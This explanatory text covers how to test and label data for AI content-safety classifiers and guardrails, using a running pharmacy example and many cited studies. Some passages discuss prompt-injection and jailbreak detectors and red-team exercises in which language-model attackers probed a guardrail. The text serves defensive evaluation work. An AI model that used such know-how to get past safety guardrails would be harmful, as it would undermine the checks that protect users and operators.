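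A classifier can also fail a new test because the test contains something the classifier was not built to find. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) compared their own detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks with seven other models. One of these, protectai-v2, had an F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had written for the project, but 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. They interpret this as evidence of memorisation, since the first test overlaps with public data.

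The first test includes prompt injections and jailbreaks. The second, despite its name, consists of the 100 plain harmful requests that Chao and colleagues collected, plus 100 harmless requests on the same topics. Researchers use the harmful requests as goals for jailbreaks, but the requests themselves are not worded to trick a model.

Fomin tested what appears to be the same detector and describes it as a dedicated prompt-injection detector. It flagged none of the plain harmful requests in Fomin's data, 73.6% of the jailbreaks and all of the attempts to extract a password. Its zero on JailbreakBench is therefore to be expected even if it had memorised nothing. However, it also did poorly on part of the task it was built for, catching only 8% of the injections hidden in emails and other material.

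Neves and colleagues also present the zero as the best F1 at any threshold, which it cannot be. Half of the 200 prompts are harmful, so a threshold low enough to flag everything gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.667. The 0.000 must come from a threshold at which the detector flagged no harmful prompts. The detector's AUC on the same prompts was 0.600, slightly better than guessing.

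GuardNet's own F1 fell from 0.92 on the first test to 0.714 on the second. This result is more informative because GuardNet's training data included harmful content as well as attacks. An F1 of 0.714 is only a little better than the 0.667 from flagging everything, and at that threshold GuardNet flagged 53% of the harmless requests. The 0.92 was probably too high, because it is the best score from trying different thresholds on the same 50 prompts. At the usual threshold of 0.5, GuardNet scored 0.77 on those prompts.

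Neves and colleagues call the JailbreakBench prompts unseen, while Young counts the same benchmark among the public data that guardrails may have memorised. Whether a dataset is unseen depends on each classifier's training data, so a claim that a source was held out needs a record of that data.

Differences in purpose also affect averages over many datasets. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) ran three published guardrails on 13 safety datasets and found average accuracies of 58%, 68% and 69%. Four of the datasets contain injections hidden in other material, which a guardrail built for harmful conversations may not cover. A buyer should set aside the datasets that fall outside a classifier's stated purpose, then look at the rest one at a time.

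Faulkner and colleagues also trained models to predict whether each guardrail's verdict was correct, and tested them by leaving out one dataset at a time. The best models could identify many errors on unfamiliar datasets. But where the models gave probabilities, their average confidence differed from actual accuracy by at least 20 points. Such a model can help choose which verdicts to review, but it cannot replace labelled examples from the new source.

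### Generated data that helped on an outside test

This doesn't mean that classifiers learn only artifacts from generated data. In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a generator of records in which an AI agent uses tools over several steps, some of them unsafe. To find out whether a model trained on these records would learn about safety or just patterns specific to the generator, they trained Qwen 3.5 4B, a small general-purpose model, on 2,000 of them and tested it on R-Judge. They describe R-Judge, a benchmark from another research group, as consisting of real agent records.

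Training raised the model's accuracy on R-Judge from 81.0% to 87.6%, and its F1 from 82.0 to 87.3 out of 100. R-Judge has 564 records, so the model judged about 37 more of them correctly. A model that had learned only the generator's patterns would be unlikely to improve on records from other sources.

The experiment used one model and included no comparison with training on the same number of real records. Some of the gain may have come from practice at the task and the answer format rather than from the content of the generated records. Training the model on the same records with shuffled labels would be a useful control, because it would teach the format without teaching what is unsafe.

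Li and colleagues' result is compatible with Fomin's because Li and colleagues compared a model's results on an outside test before and after training, while Fomin compared a classifier's results on familiar and unfamiliar sources. Generated data can improve a classifier even when a test from the same generator gives it too high a score. The size of any such inflation is unknown here, because Li and colleagues report the model's accuracy on ATBench's own records only before training (45.9%). The only results they give for those records after training are for diagnosing the unsafe ones, which improved on all three measures (for example, from 6.6% to 32.2% at naming the source of the risk).

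The comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because ATBench is much harder than R-Judge. GPT-5.2 scored 90.8% on R-Judge and 69.0% on ATBench. A classifier trained on data from ATBench's generator could rely heavily on that generator's artifacts and still score higher on R-Judge than on ATBench. To allow for this, developers can run a model trained on neither source and measure how much its scores on the two tests differ.

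### When the sources share a definition of harm

Leave-one-dataset-out testing works well for finding artifacts and coverage gaps, because the held-out source may lack phrases that a generator uses often and may include kinds of message that the generator never produces.

Whether holding out a source can reveal errors in the policy depends on who labelled that source. If the pharmacy bought test data from three companies that all applied its eight rules, the classifier would do well on travellers' questions whichever dataset the developers held out, even though the rule for those questions was faulty. Another pharmacy, labelling a dataset under its own rules, might mark the same questions "allow", and the classifier's apparent errors on that dataset would then lead the developers to the faulty rule.

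Developers can lose this evidence at the first step, when they convert every dataset to a common set of labels. If they relabel the other pharmacy's data under their own policy, the disagreements disappear. But if they keep the original labels, some of the disagreements will reflect legitimate differences between the two businesses. The best course is to keep both sets of labels and have someone who knows the purpose of the rules read the examples where the labels differ.

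*CompanionSafe* (2026) tested its classifier for conversations with AI companions on 1,391 dialogues from an outside dataset not used in training. The classifier was right on 73.5% of them, while calling every dialogue safe would have been right on 69.8%, so the test gave a useful warning about performance on real conversations. However, the outside dataset uses the same 13 harm categories as the training data, so it cannot reveal a kind of harm that those categories omit.

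## Collecting test examples that do not come from the policy

Whether a test can expose an error in the policy depends on where its examples and labels come from, so developers should record who or what wrote, selected and labelled each example (its provenance). The table gives answers to five questions about provenance for three tests the pharmacy could use.

| Question | Generated test | Customers' messages, labelled under the policy | Messages from an outside pharmacist |
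|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rules? | The developers | The developers | The pharmacist, working from the policy's purpose |
| Who chose the situations? | The developers, through their list of rules | Customers | The pharmacist |
| Who wrote the text? | The generator | Customers | The pharmacist |
| Who labelled it? | The developers, through their instructions to the generator | Staff who apply the policy | The pharmacist |
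| Who set the criterion of success? | The developers: the verdict matches the policy | The developers: the verdict matches the policy | The owners: the customer gets the right treatment |

A source of test examples is independent only in the respects in which it differs from the training pipeline. Customers' messages can expose a coverage gap, because customers chose the situations and the wording. But if the staff who label those messages apply the rule against travellers' questions, the messages can't show that the rule is wrong. The pharmacist's messages could expose both a coverage gap and a wrong rule.

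A published test can be only partly independent of the system it tests. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that gives a language model a list of the requests an AI agent may accept and has it block the rest. The paper introduces a test of 2,180 messages for four kinds of agent, such as banking and travel assistants. The text came from an existing benchmark, fixed templates and Claude, not from the model under test, but the labels came from the same list that the guardrail enforces.

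With only a general description of each agent, the model was right on 85.7% of the 2,000 messages in the main comparison. With the list, it was right on 93.2%, and on 95.9% after the researchers reworded the list in response to the model's errors. Some of this gain came from the test design, because the labels were based on the list and the first version did not include it. If the list had left out a service that customers need, each refusal to provide that service would have counted as correct.

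### Sampling real traffic

A product's own traffic is the best evidence of what its users ask and how they phrase it. The main difficulty is that harmful messages are rare. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is an early account of how OpenAI dealt with this when it built a moderation classifier. Only 0.04% of the prompts OpenAI sampled involved self-harm, so finding 100 of them at random would mean reading about 250,000 prompts.

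They instead had the current classifier score a large random sample of messages, then chose some to label at random, some because they had high scores, and some because their scores were close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. In an experiment, about 40% of the messages chosen in these three ways contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of messages chosen only at random.

Real messages also made a large difference to training. Markov and colleagues measured performance on OpenAI's traffic with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. For self-harm, a classifier trained on public data scored 0.063. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised this only to 0.086, and adding 60,000 labelled messages from real traffic raised it to 0.621. The synthetic examples helped more in some other categories, such as hate, where the score rose from 0.417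 to 0.551. The classifier trained on real traffic had an advantage because the test messages came from the same source, but it would keep that advantage in use, since OpenAI built it for that traffic.

Using the classifier to help choose which messages to label can make labelling affordable, but it can also bias the test. Harmful messages that the classifier confidently scores as harmless are rarely chosen, so its measured recall is too high. Developers can use the high-scoring and uncertain messages to find problems, but they should estimate error rates from randomly chosen messages or correct for how they chose the others.

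More recent work selects messages without relying on the classifier's verdict. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Sangfor updates its guardrail. The system represents each conversation's meaning as a list of numbers, then measures the conversation's average distance from the ten nearest training examples. It keeps conversations that are farther away than 99% of training examples are from their own neighbours, and groups similar ones. When a group reaches 30 conversations, security staff decide whether it represents a new kind of harm.

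This method can find a missing subject even when the classifier is confidently wrong about it, but it is much less likely to find a wrong rule. The pharmacy's generator wrote 1,250 travellers' questions, so real ones would be close to the training data and wouldn't stand out. A kind of harm that produces fewer than 30 messages would also go unreviewed.

A general test can miss serious weaknesses on a particular subject. The guardrail Sangfor released in March 2026 had F1 scores between 77 and 94 out of 100 on six public benchmarks. On a test drawn mainly from real traffic, it caught only 42.6% of requests for help with gambling and wrongly flagged 17.8% of harmless messages on the subject. The gambling figures don't estimate its overall error rate, because Ming and colleagues chose the subject after the guardrail had failed on it.

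Privacy is another obstacle. Markov and colleagues couldn't release their test set of production messages for privacy and legal reasons, so they also published results on a separate set of public text. Outsiders could check those results, but not the production results, which mattered most to OpenAI. Inside a company, privacy rules also limit what testers can see and how long they can keep it. Uber redacts or minimises the messages it retains, restricts access to them and deletes them after a set period.

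Redaction can also remove what a labeller needs to know. If software replaces every name in the pharmacy's messages with the same marker, nobody can tell whether the customer and the patient on the prescription are the same person. The developers could instead replace each person's name with a consistent label, such as "Person A" or "Person B", so that labellers can still tell people apart.

### Public chat logs

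A company with no traffic of its own can use conversations that other chatbots' users agreed to release. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) built an early test of this kind from 10,166 messages that people sent to Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, over two weeks. They judged 7.1% of the messages toxic. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 11.7% of the toxic messages in their test.

Lin and colleagues blamed the difference between chatbots and social media. Most earlier training data came from social media, where people tend to state their views directly, whereas chatbot users ask questions and give instructions. A small language model trained on six older datasets caught 37.2% of the toxic messages, and the same model trained on part of ToxicChat caught 68.7%. Because the researchers had split ToxicChat at random, the second version also had the advantage of being tested on messages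 from the same source as its training data.

Two years later, many classifiers still had trouble with these messages. *AprielGuard* (2025) reports F1 scores on ToxicChat that range from 0.42 to 0.81.

The best-known public log, *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), is much larger. The researchers offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed, on two separate screens, to let them publish their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected about a million conversations in 68 languages from some 205,000 internet addresses. At least one of two automated tools flagged 10.5% of users' messages as toxic, but the two agreed on only 3.7%. When the researchers checked messages that only one tool had flagged, most were toxic, so a tester who used a single tool to find harmful examples would miss many of them.

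WildChat contains few examples of many kinds of harm. Sexual content accounted for 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged. Zhao and colleagues also warn that their users were unusual. The service ran on a website for AI developers, so many users probably worked in computing. The service's anonymity may also have attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a service that requires an account. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of the personal information people give to chatbots, raises the same concern about sensitive and forbidden tasks.

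The share of toxic messages varies greatly between logs, even when the same tool measures it. OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat but 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people chose to share. *ShareChat* (2025), a newer collection from several chatbot services, reports 2.9%. A company can't assume that its users will resemble any of these groups, so it shouldn't use a public log's rate to predict its classifier's precision.

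Newer releases are larger but need more preparation. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) used a version of WildChat with 3.2 million conversations. Its publishers had removed another 1.54 million as toxic, so it is a poor source of harmful test messages. It still has harmless ones, but many are repeats. The researchers removed exact duplicates and non-English conversations, which left about 1.02 million, and then a filter for repeated phrases cut these to 248,000. If developers sampled such a log without removing repeats, a few popular prompts could dominate the test.

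A pharmacy can use logs like these to learn how people write to chatbots, including their typos and switches between languages. The logs are less useful for finding situations specific to its business, because few people ask a general chatbot to fill a prescription.

### Complaints and incident reports

Complaints can reveal a subject that nobody thought to test. Ming and colleagues report that Sangfor learns of missing categories of harm mainly from the companies that use its guardrail. For example, a bank noticed that the guardrail had let through requests for help with gambling. This evidence was independent of Sangfor's rules because the situation came from the bank, the bank's customers wrote the text, and the bank judged the situation harmful.

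Complaints are easy to collect, but they mostly reveal wrongful blocks. A traveller who can't get blood-pressure tablets has a reason to appeal against the pharmacy's block, if the assistant offers a way to do so, while someone who has just bought medicine on a relative's prescription has no reason to report the error. Reports from pharmacists, doctors or the police are more likely to reveal harm the classifier missed, but only when someone notices the consequences.

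The number of complaints is also a poor measure of the error rate, because some users leave without complaining and others appeal against correct decisions. The developers should use each report to search their traffic for similar messages, and have someone label those messages according to the policy's purpose.

### Experts, attackers and outside evaluators

Subject experts can supply situations too rare to appear in a sample of traffic. A pharmacist might write about a parent collecting a child's medicine, where the classifier must distinguish a legitimate helper from someone using another person's prescription. General safety datasets contain few such cases. *ExpGuard* (2026) deals with moderation in specialised fields, and *PAM* (2025) describes the related ExpGuardMix test as having 2,275 examples, focused on finance, medicine and law.

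Experts are expensive, and they don't write like customers. A pharmacist may use the correct name of a drug where a customer would misspell it or describe the colour of the tablet. The developers can reduce this problem by asking the expert for situations and asking other people to put them into words. The developers shouldn't show the expert the policy first, because its list of rules would influence which situations the expert chooses.

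Red teamers can find weaknesses that ordinary users would seldom encounter. At OpenAI, Markov and colleagues had staff attack each new version of the classifier. The staff found that it gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because many hateful training examples were short tweets. The classifier also treated "I hate black cats!" as hateful. Both problems made the classifier block harmless text, so red teamers would miss them if they looked only for ways to get harmful text through.

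The results of red teaming depend on the attackers' skill, time and knowledge. At Uber, Pal and colleagues used language models as attackers and gave them different amounts of information about the guardrail. The exact list of allowed requests helped the attackers most. Even then, the guardrail blocked over 85% of attacks by the most capable model. But the attacking models refused to write between 17% and 71% of the opening attacks, so the test may have been easier to pass than one with determined human attackers.

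An attack's success rate also doesn't measure the error rate on ordinary traffic, because attackers keep trying until something works. Someone must decide what counts as a success. If a red teamer persuaded the pharmacy's assistant to fill a relative's prescription, a judge who applied the policy would record no failure, because the policy doesn't forbid this.

An outside institute can choose its own situations, labels and criterion of success. Young, a university researcher, found that two published guardrails answered a harmful request instead of judging it, in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. Young identified these answers with an automated search for long conversational replies and checked a sample by hand. A developer's test that only compared verdicts with labels might have recorded them as formatting errors.

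Companies control whether outside evaluators can access their classifiers. Young left out commercial moderation services because their terms restrict adversarial testing. An institute may also use a definition of harm that doesn't suit the product, as happened with some of Young's prompts. If the company fixes this by having the institute label examples according to the company's policy, the evaluation can no longer show that the policy is wrong.

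### Other organisations' datasets

Existing datasets are the easiest source of test examples, and Fomin found that scores often fall when developers hold out a whole dataset. However, the labels in these datasets follow someone else's rules. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which presents an image classifier from Google, shows pictures that another dataset had labelled as sexual, violent or illegal but that Google's annotators relabelled as acceptable under the company's own policy.

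Relabelling made the dataset suitable for measuring whether the classifier followed Google's policy, but only the original labels could have challenged that policy.

Datasets with different names may still share examples, as with JailbreakBench. *ExpGuard* notes that the SafeRLHF test takes its prompts from the same pool as BeaverTails, another safety dataset.

Public tests become less useful as other developers train on them. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) used ToxicChat and three other public datasets for both training and testing. Roblox's guardrail, described in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), was trained on all the training prompts in WildGuardMix and tested on its separate test portion, among other benchmarks. This is a normal way to use a split dataset, but the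 result measures performance on a source the model was trained on.

Official test examples sometimes end up in training data. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) combined the official training and test portions of WildGuardMix and BeaverTails, then divided them again. The study kept its new test set separate from training, but anyone who later ran its classifiers on the official tests could be testing them on examples they were trained on.

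A developer can control its own training data but usually can't find out everything that was used to train the language model its classifier is built on. Examples that the developer collected privately, or that people wrote after the model's training ended, are less likely to have been in that training data than examples from a public test.

### How a test loses its independence

Developers naturally want to fix the failures that an independent test exposes. They might add a rule, generate examples for it and retrain. The old test then shows whether the fix worked on the cases they have read, but no longer how the classifier would do on new ones.

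Suppose a test contains 500 harmful messages from real traffic. The classifier catches 350, or 70%. It misses 100 that belong to one common category the policy omits, and 50 that are each unusual in a different way. The developers read all 150 failures and fix every one, so recall on the test rises to 100%.

They then collect 500 new harmful messages with the same mix. The classifier catches the 350 familiar ones and the 100 from the newly covered category, but misses the 50 unusual ones because they are unusual in new ways. Its recall is 90%, so 20 points of the original improvement were real and the other 10 came from fitting the test.

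Uber's experiment shows one way to check whether an improvement holds on unseen messages. Pal and colleagues first reworded their list after reading the guardrail's errors, and accuracy on the same messages rose from 93.2% to 95.9%. They then split the messages into two halves, used errors from one half to revise the list, and tested both lists on the other half. Accuracy was 92.4% with the first list and 96.0% with the revised one, so the improvement did not depend on having seen the test messages. Both halves still came from the same sources and were labeled using the same kind of list, so this check could not expose a mistake in the list's purpose.

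Developers can also fit a classifier to a test without reading any of its messages, for example by trying ten thresholds or ten versions and keeping the one with the best score. Sangfor releases a new version when its F1 on the new kind of threat reaches 95 and its scores on earlier threats have not fallen too far. Two of the six versions that Ming and colleagues describe first scored 92.65 and 93.46, and further training raised their scores to 96.65 and 98.44. These scores appear to come from the same tests as the final results. The gains are probably too large to be luck, but a fresh sample would give a fairer estimate of the final scores.

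A test set's provenance record should list every use of the set as well as its origin. A set of real messages that has guided three revisions of the policy is still realistic, but it is no longer fully independent of the policy, because the choice of situations in the policy now partly comes from the same source as the test.

### A rule for reserving and relabelling examples

Uber's procedure for updating its guardrail avoids much of this problem. Before anyone proposes a change, the company divides its examples into a discovery pool, which staff can use to find and fix errors, and separate pools for testing. It doesn't split related conversations, near-duplicates or variants of the same attack across pools. It also limits how many examples come from any one source, so that a single persistent user can't dominate the test.

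The testing pools contain clear cases that every version of the classifier should get right, difficult or hostile cases, and messages sampled from real traffic. A new version has to pass on all three. The clear cases can stay the same for years because they test whether a new version has broken something that used to work. The traffic samples need regular replacement.

A smaller company could adopt the following rule:

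1. Divide new examples into a working set and a reserved set before anyone studies them.
2. Let developers read the working set freely and use it to change the policy, the training data or the threshold.
3. Have someone outside the development team run the reserved set when a version is ready, and report only the scores.
4. If anyone uses failures from the reserved set to make a change, move that set into the working set and collect a new one.

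The developers can divide the examples by author or by date. Dividing by author keeps one person's habits and repeated requests from appearing in both sets. The study of user simulators divided WildChat this way. The method is only approximate for anonymous logs. WildChat, for example, identifies people by internet address, and Zhao and colleagues found that some addresses changed mid-conversation.

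Dividing by date means developing the classifier on older messages and testing it on newer ones. This is closer to real use, because a deployed classifier judges messages written after its training. It can also reveal new slang or new kinds of request. The same customers may appear on both sides of the cutoff date, so a company with enough data should test on later messages from new customers. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* suggests collecting data continuously because online content and platforms' rules change.

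Labels need the same care as messages. For unlabelled traffic, Uber has a stronger language model decide whether each interaction falls within the agent's permitted functions. The model can't copy the guardrail's verdict because it doesn't see it. People then review the cases where the model and the guardrail disagree, and a sample of those where they agree. But the model is given the same description of permitted functions that the guardrail enforces, so only the reviewers can notice errors in that description.

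A policy change can make many labels out of date at once. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li et al., 2026) studied 50,000 posts from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu about hostility between men and women. Expert moderators sorted the posts into four risk levels. When new exemptions were added to the policy, 10,000 of the posts received different labels.

Lu and colleagues kept the same posts and the same split between training and test data, so they could measure the effect of the change alone. A fine-tuned model's average precision fell from 77.2% to 65.1%, and its average recall fell from 76.6% to 65.6%. Developers who kept using the old labels could have missed this decline. They might also have rejected a better version, as the pharmacy would if it judged its corrected classifier by its old test.

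The researchers' system classifies a post by finding similar past cases and counting their labels. After they updated the labels of the stored cases, its precision fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%, and its recall from 83.9% to 82.8%. Such a system doesn't need retraining, but someone still has to decide which past cases the new policy affects.

Developers should store each label with the date, the labeller and the version of the policy. When a rule changes, they can search for the examples it might affect and relabel those first, then check a random sample of the rest for cases the search missed.

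Specification labels have to change whenever the rules do, but intended labels should change only when the owners change what they want. If the pharmacy dropped its mistaken ban on travellers' questions, a reserved set that an outside pharmacist had labelled by purpose would need no correction. The set could also have exposed the mistake before the policy changed.

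## Labelling independent examples and estimating the real error rate

If the pharmacy's staff label requests using the eight rules, even a test made of real requests cannot show that a rule is wrong or missing. The classifier would still be marked correct for blocking a traveller or for allowing an order on a relative's prescription.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, describes the same problem in content moderation. Platforms usually measure moderation quality by having experts audit a sample of decisions, but the auditors share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they audit. If the rulebook is wrong, the audit can be wrong too, and nobody inside the process would notice.

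A language model that reads the policy also produces specification labels. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Every day a language model labels a new sample using an expert-reviewed description of the policy. The standard is "strict coherence with the written policy", so Pinterest counts it as an error when the model flags borderline content that the policy permits.

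A model may even describe a problem and have no category for it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model scored each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation. People who read the transcripts confirmed 30 recurring problems, and 15 of them, such as losing track of the cart, fitted none of the three categories. In 114 conversations the model's comments described a problem with the cart or order confirmation, and it filed 113 of them under brand voice. These percentages come from one small product and may not hold elsewhere, but a model restricted to the pharmacy's eight rules would have the same difficulty. It might comment that a customer is ordering on a sister's prescription, but it would still have to answer "allow" because no rule covers this.

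### Labelling each request twice

To separate the classifier's errors from the policy's, the developers need both the specification label, S, and the intended label, H, for the same requests. A policy group assigns S by applying the eight rules. A purpose group assigns H without seeing the rules, using only the owners' statement: "Stop people getting prescription medicines without a prescription, and help everyone else."

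1. The developers draw requests at random from real traffic and hide the classifier's decisions from all labellers.
2. At least two people in each group label every request independently.
3. The policy group names the rule behind each label, and the purpose group gives a reason.
4. Each group corrects its own slips and marks any request on which its members still disagree.
5. The owners review every request on which the two groups differ, and a random sample of those on which they agree.

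Hiding the decisions matters because people tend to agree with a verdict they can see. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), for example, acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the machine judge's verdict, which biases labels towards it. The third step records which guideline labellers applied. According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), labellers usually don't note this, so the link between a rule and its labels is lost.

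The table shows what the developers would find if both groups labelled all 100,000 requests from the winter month without mistakes.

| Classifier | Policy's label (S) | Intended label (H) | Requests | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Block | Block | 665 | Correct |
| Allow | Allow | Allow | 98,401.5 | Correct |
| Allow | Block | Block | 35 | Classifier error (a miss) |
| Block | Allow | Allow | 98.5 | Classifier error (a false positive) |
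| Allow | Allow | Block | 285 | Specification error that the classifier repeats |
| Block | Block | Allow | 475 | Specification error that the classifier repeats |
| Block | Allow | Block | 15 | Specification error that the classifier avoids |
| Allow | Block | Allow | 25 | Specification error that the classifier avoids |

Better training or a better threshold could fix the 133.5 classifier errors, but only a change to the policy could fix the 760 policy errors that the classifier repeats. On another 40 requests, the policy label is wrong and the classifier disagrees with it, so it treats the customer correctly. A test that uses policy labels would count those 40 as failures.

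### Applying one standard or recording many

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways to label material on which people reasonably disagree. In prescriptive annotation, labellers set aside their own views and apply one belief set out in the guidelines. In descriptive annotation, labellers give their own views, as in a survey.

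To show the contrast between descriptive and prescriptive labelling, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to answer whether it met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition of hate speech.

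| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines made the labels much more consistent, though not necessarily correct. The control group's result suggests that members of the purpose group may disagree often, because their one-sentence statement is about as brief as a short definition. However, getting medicine without a prescription is a narrower idea than hate, which may reduce disagreement.

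A company that enforces a policy has good reasons to prefer prescriptive labels. It needs a classifier that behaves consistently, and outsiders can read the guidelines and challenge them. Disagreement between annotators is also useful, because it means somebody misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate. But no guidelines cover every case, and whoever writes them may overlook the views of a minority.

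Descriptive labels preserve labellers' differing views and show how acceptable a decision would be to different users. They are expensive to collect well, because the labellers have to represent a population. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 examples. Sincere differences of opinion are also hard to tell from mistakes.

The purpose group's task combines features of both, because its members apply the owners' aim instead of their own but have to judge for themselves what serves it. The developers should therefore choose people who know the subject, such as pharmacists, and ask the owners to settle any question the statement doesn't answer.

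### Asking about facts or about violations

The form of the question also changes the labels. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. The researchers gathered 2,000 images or texts for each rule, and 20 people labelled each item under each of two conditions.

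In the factual condition, people said whether each of three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers recorded a violation if a person reported any of them. In the normative condition, people read the rule and said whether the item broke it.

The two conditions should logically give the same result, but people found more violations in the factual condition under all four rules. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. The two conditions gave significantly different labels for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Telling people in the factual condition about the setting, such as an office or school, did not explain the gap.

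Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each kind of label and tested them against the normative labels. Models trained on factual labels incorrectly flagged more violations. The drop in accuracy was comparable to that from adding 20% to 40% random noise to the training labels.

One possible explanation is that people give others the benefit of the doubt when a label accuses them of breaking a rule. This doesn't mean the more lenient labels are always better, and Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether judges should settle the facts first. Their participants were online workers applying invented rules, so experts might behave differently. Balagopalan and colleagues class both of Röttger and colleagues' approaches as factual, because even the prescriptive group judged what a post was rather than whether it broke a platform's rule.

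For the pharmacy, both groups of labellers should therefore answer the same question, such as "Should the assistant block this request?", with one group applying the rules and the other applying the statement of purpose. If the policy group instead ticked features such as "mentions travel" while the purpose group decided whether to help the customer, some of the differences between S and H would come from the form of the question.

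### When labellers disagree

Some disagreement will remain. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* reports that pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of its BeaverTails examples, even when both models came from the same family. Replacing the purpose group with a single model would hide this variation.

Better guidelines reduce disagreement between labellers only up to a point. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) reports a study in which five people labelled each item, using guidelines revised after a trial on about 50 samples. The paper attributes the remaining disagreement to borderline cases rather than unclear guidelines, because all five people chose different labels for only about 1% of items. That is weak evidence, since five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ only about 4% of the time. Reading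 the labellers' reasons is a better way to find the cause.

Labels that two people agree on also need checking. In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two people labelled 1,000 Arabic posts that used the language of anxiety, and they agreed on 511. Two of the study's authors then reviewed those 511 against the guidelines and changed 120 of the labels (23.5%). Some of the changes may reflect a new interpretation of the categories rather than mistakes by the labellers.

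A minority label may be correct. If one of three pharmacists would refuse to let a mother order tablets for her adult son, that pharmacist may know about a form of abuse the others have never seen. The owners should hear the reason before they decide. If they can't decide, the developers should mark the request as contested and calculate the results with each label.

### Estimating recall from a sample

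The pharmacy's classifier had a recall of 68% in the winter month, but its developers would see only that it flagged about 1,254 requests and let 98,746 through.

The purpose group can label all the flagged requests. It finds 680 harmful ones, so precision is 54%. Another 475 are travellers' questions, so a random sample of 100 flagged requests would include about 38 of them. Labellers who judge by purpose therefore need to label only a small sample to detect a wrongful ban.

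Misses are harder to find, because only 320 of the 98,746 unflagged requests are harmful. Suppose the purpose group labels a random sample of 3,000 and finds 10 misses. Each request in the sample represents about 33 unflagged ones, so the estimated total is 329 misses:

Estimated recall = 680 / (680 + 329) = 67%

This is close to the truth, but it is based on only ten misses. The 95% interval for that count runs from about 5 to 18, which corresponds to 158 to 605 misses in the month, so recall could be anywhere from 53% to 81%. About nine of the ten misses would be orders in another person's name, so the sample would make the missing rule clear even though its recall estimate is imprecise.

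Contested labels widen the range of estimates. If the purpose group could not agree on four more of the 3,000 requests, counting those four as harmless would give an estimate of 67%, and counting them as harmful would give 60%.

If the group had found no misses, the developers still could not claim a recall of 100%. When a random sample of n items contains no misses, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce a sample without misses less than 5% of the time. For 3,000 requests the limit is 0.1%, or about 99 misses in the month, so recall would be at least 87%. A rare kind of harm could also be absent from the sample. If 50 of the month's unflagged requests involved such a harm, a sample of 3,000 would have a 22% chance of containing none of them.

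Estimating the rate of rare misses precisely takes a very large sample. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculated how many randomly sampled examples must be labelled to estimate a rate to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence. Estimating a rate of 1% takes 9,508 labels, and 0.1% takes 95,941. By the same formula, the pharmacy would need about 29,500 labels, and would still know only that its recall was between roughly 64% and 73%.

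User reports are a cheaper check, but they can only set an upper limit on recall. Agarwal and colleagues point out that each confirmed report of a miss lowers that limit, even if few people report. If pharmacists and doctors reported 100 different misses from the winter month and the owners confirmed them, recall could be no higher than 680/780, or 87%. Receiving no reports would prove nothing about recall. Agarwal and colleagues define a miss by the platform's own policy, whereas the pharmacy would have to confirm reports by purpose.

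### Choosing which requests to label

Labelling only the unflagged requests with the highest scores would save effort but miss most orders in another person's name, because the classifier learned to treat these as ordinary requests and gives them low scores.

Suppose the 2,000 highest-scoring unflagged requests include all 35 misses from the three covered categories and none of the 285 orders in another person's name. Developers who label only those 2,000 would calculate a recall of 680/715, or 95%, and would not learn that a rule was missing.

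Developers can remove this bias by also sampling some low-scoring requests. In stratified sampling, they divide the requests into groups, label a random sample from each, and weight each group's result by its size. Wei and colleagues used a separate classifier's scores to form the groups when they estimated how many personal attacks moderators removed in six Reddit communities. This required 15% to 42% fewer labels than plain random sampling. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people supply the labels and every group is sampled.

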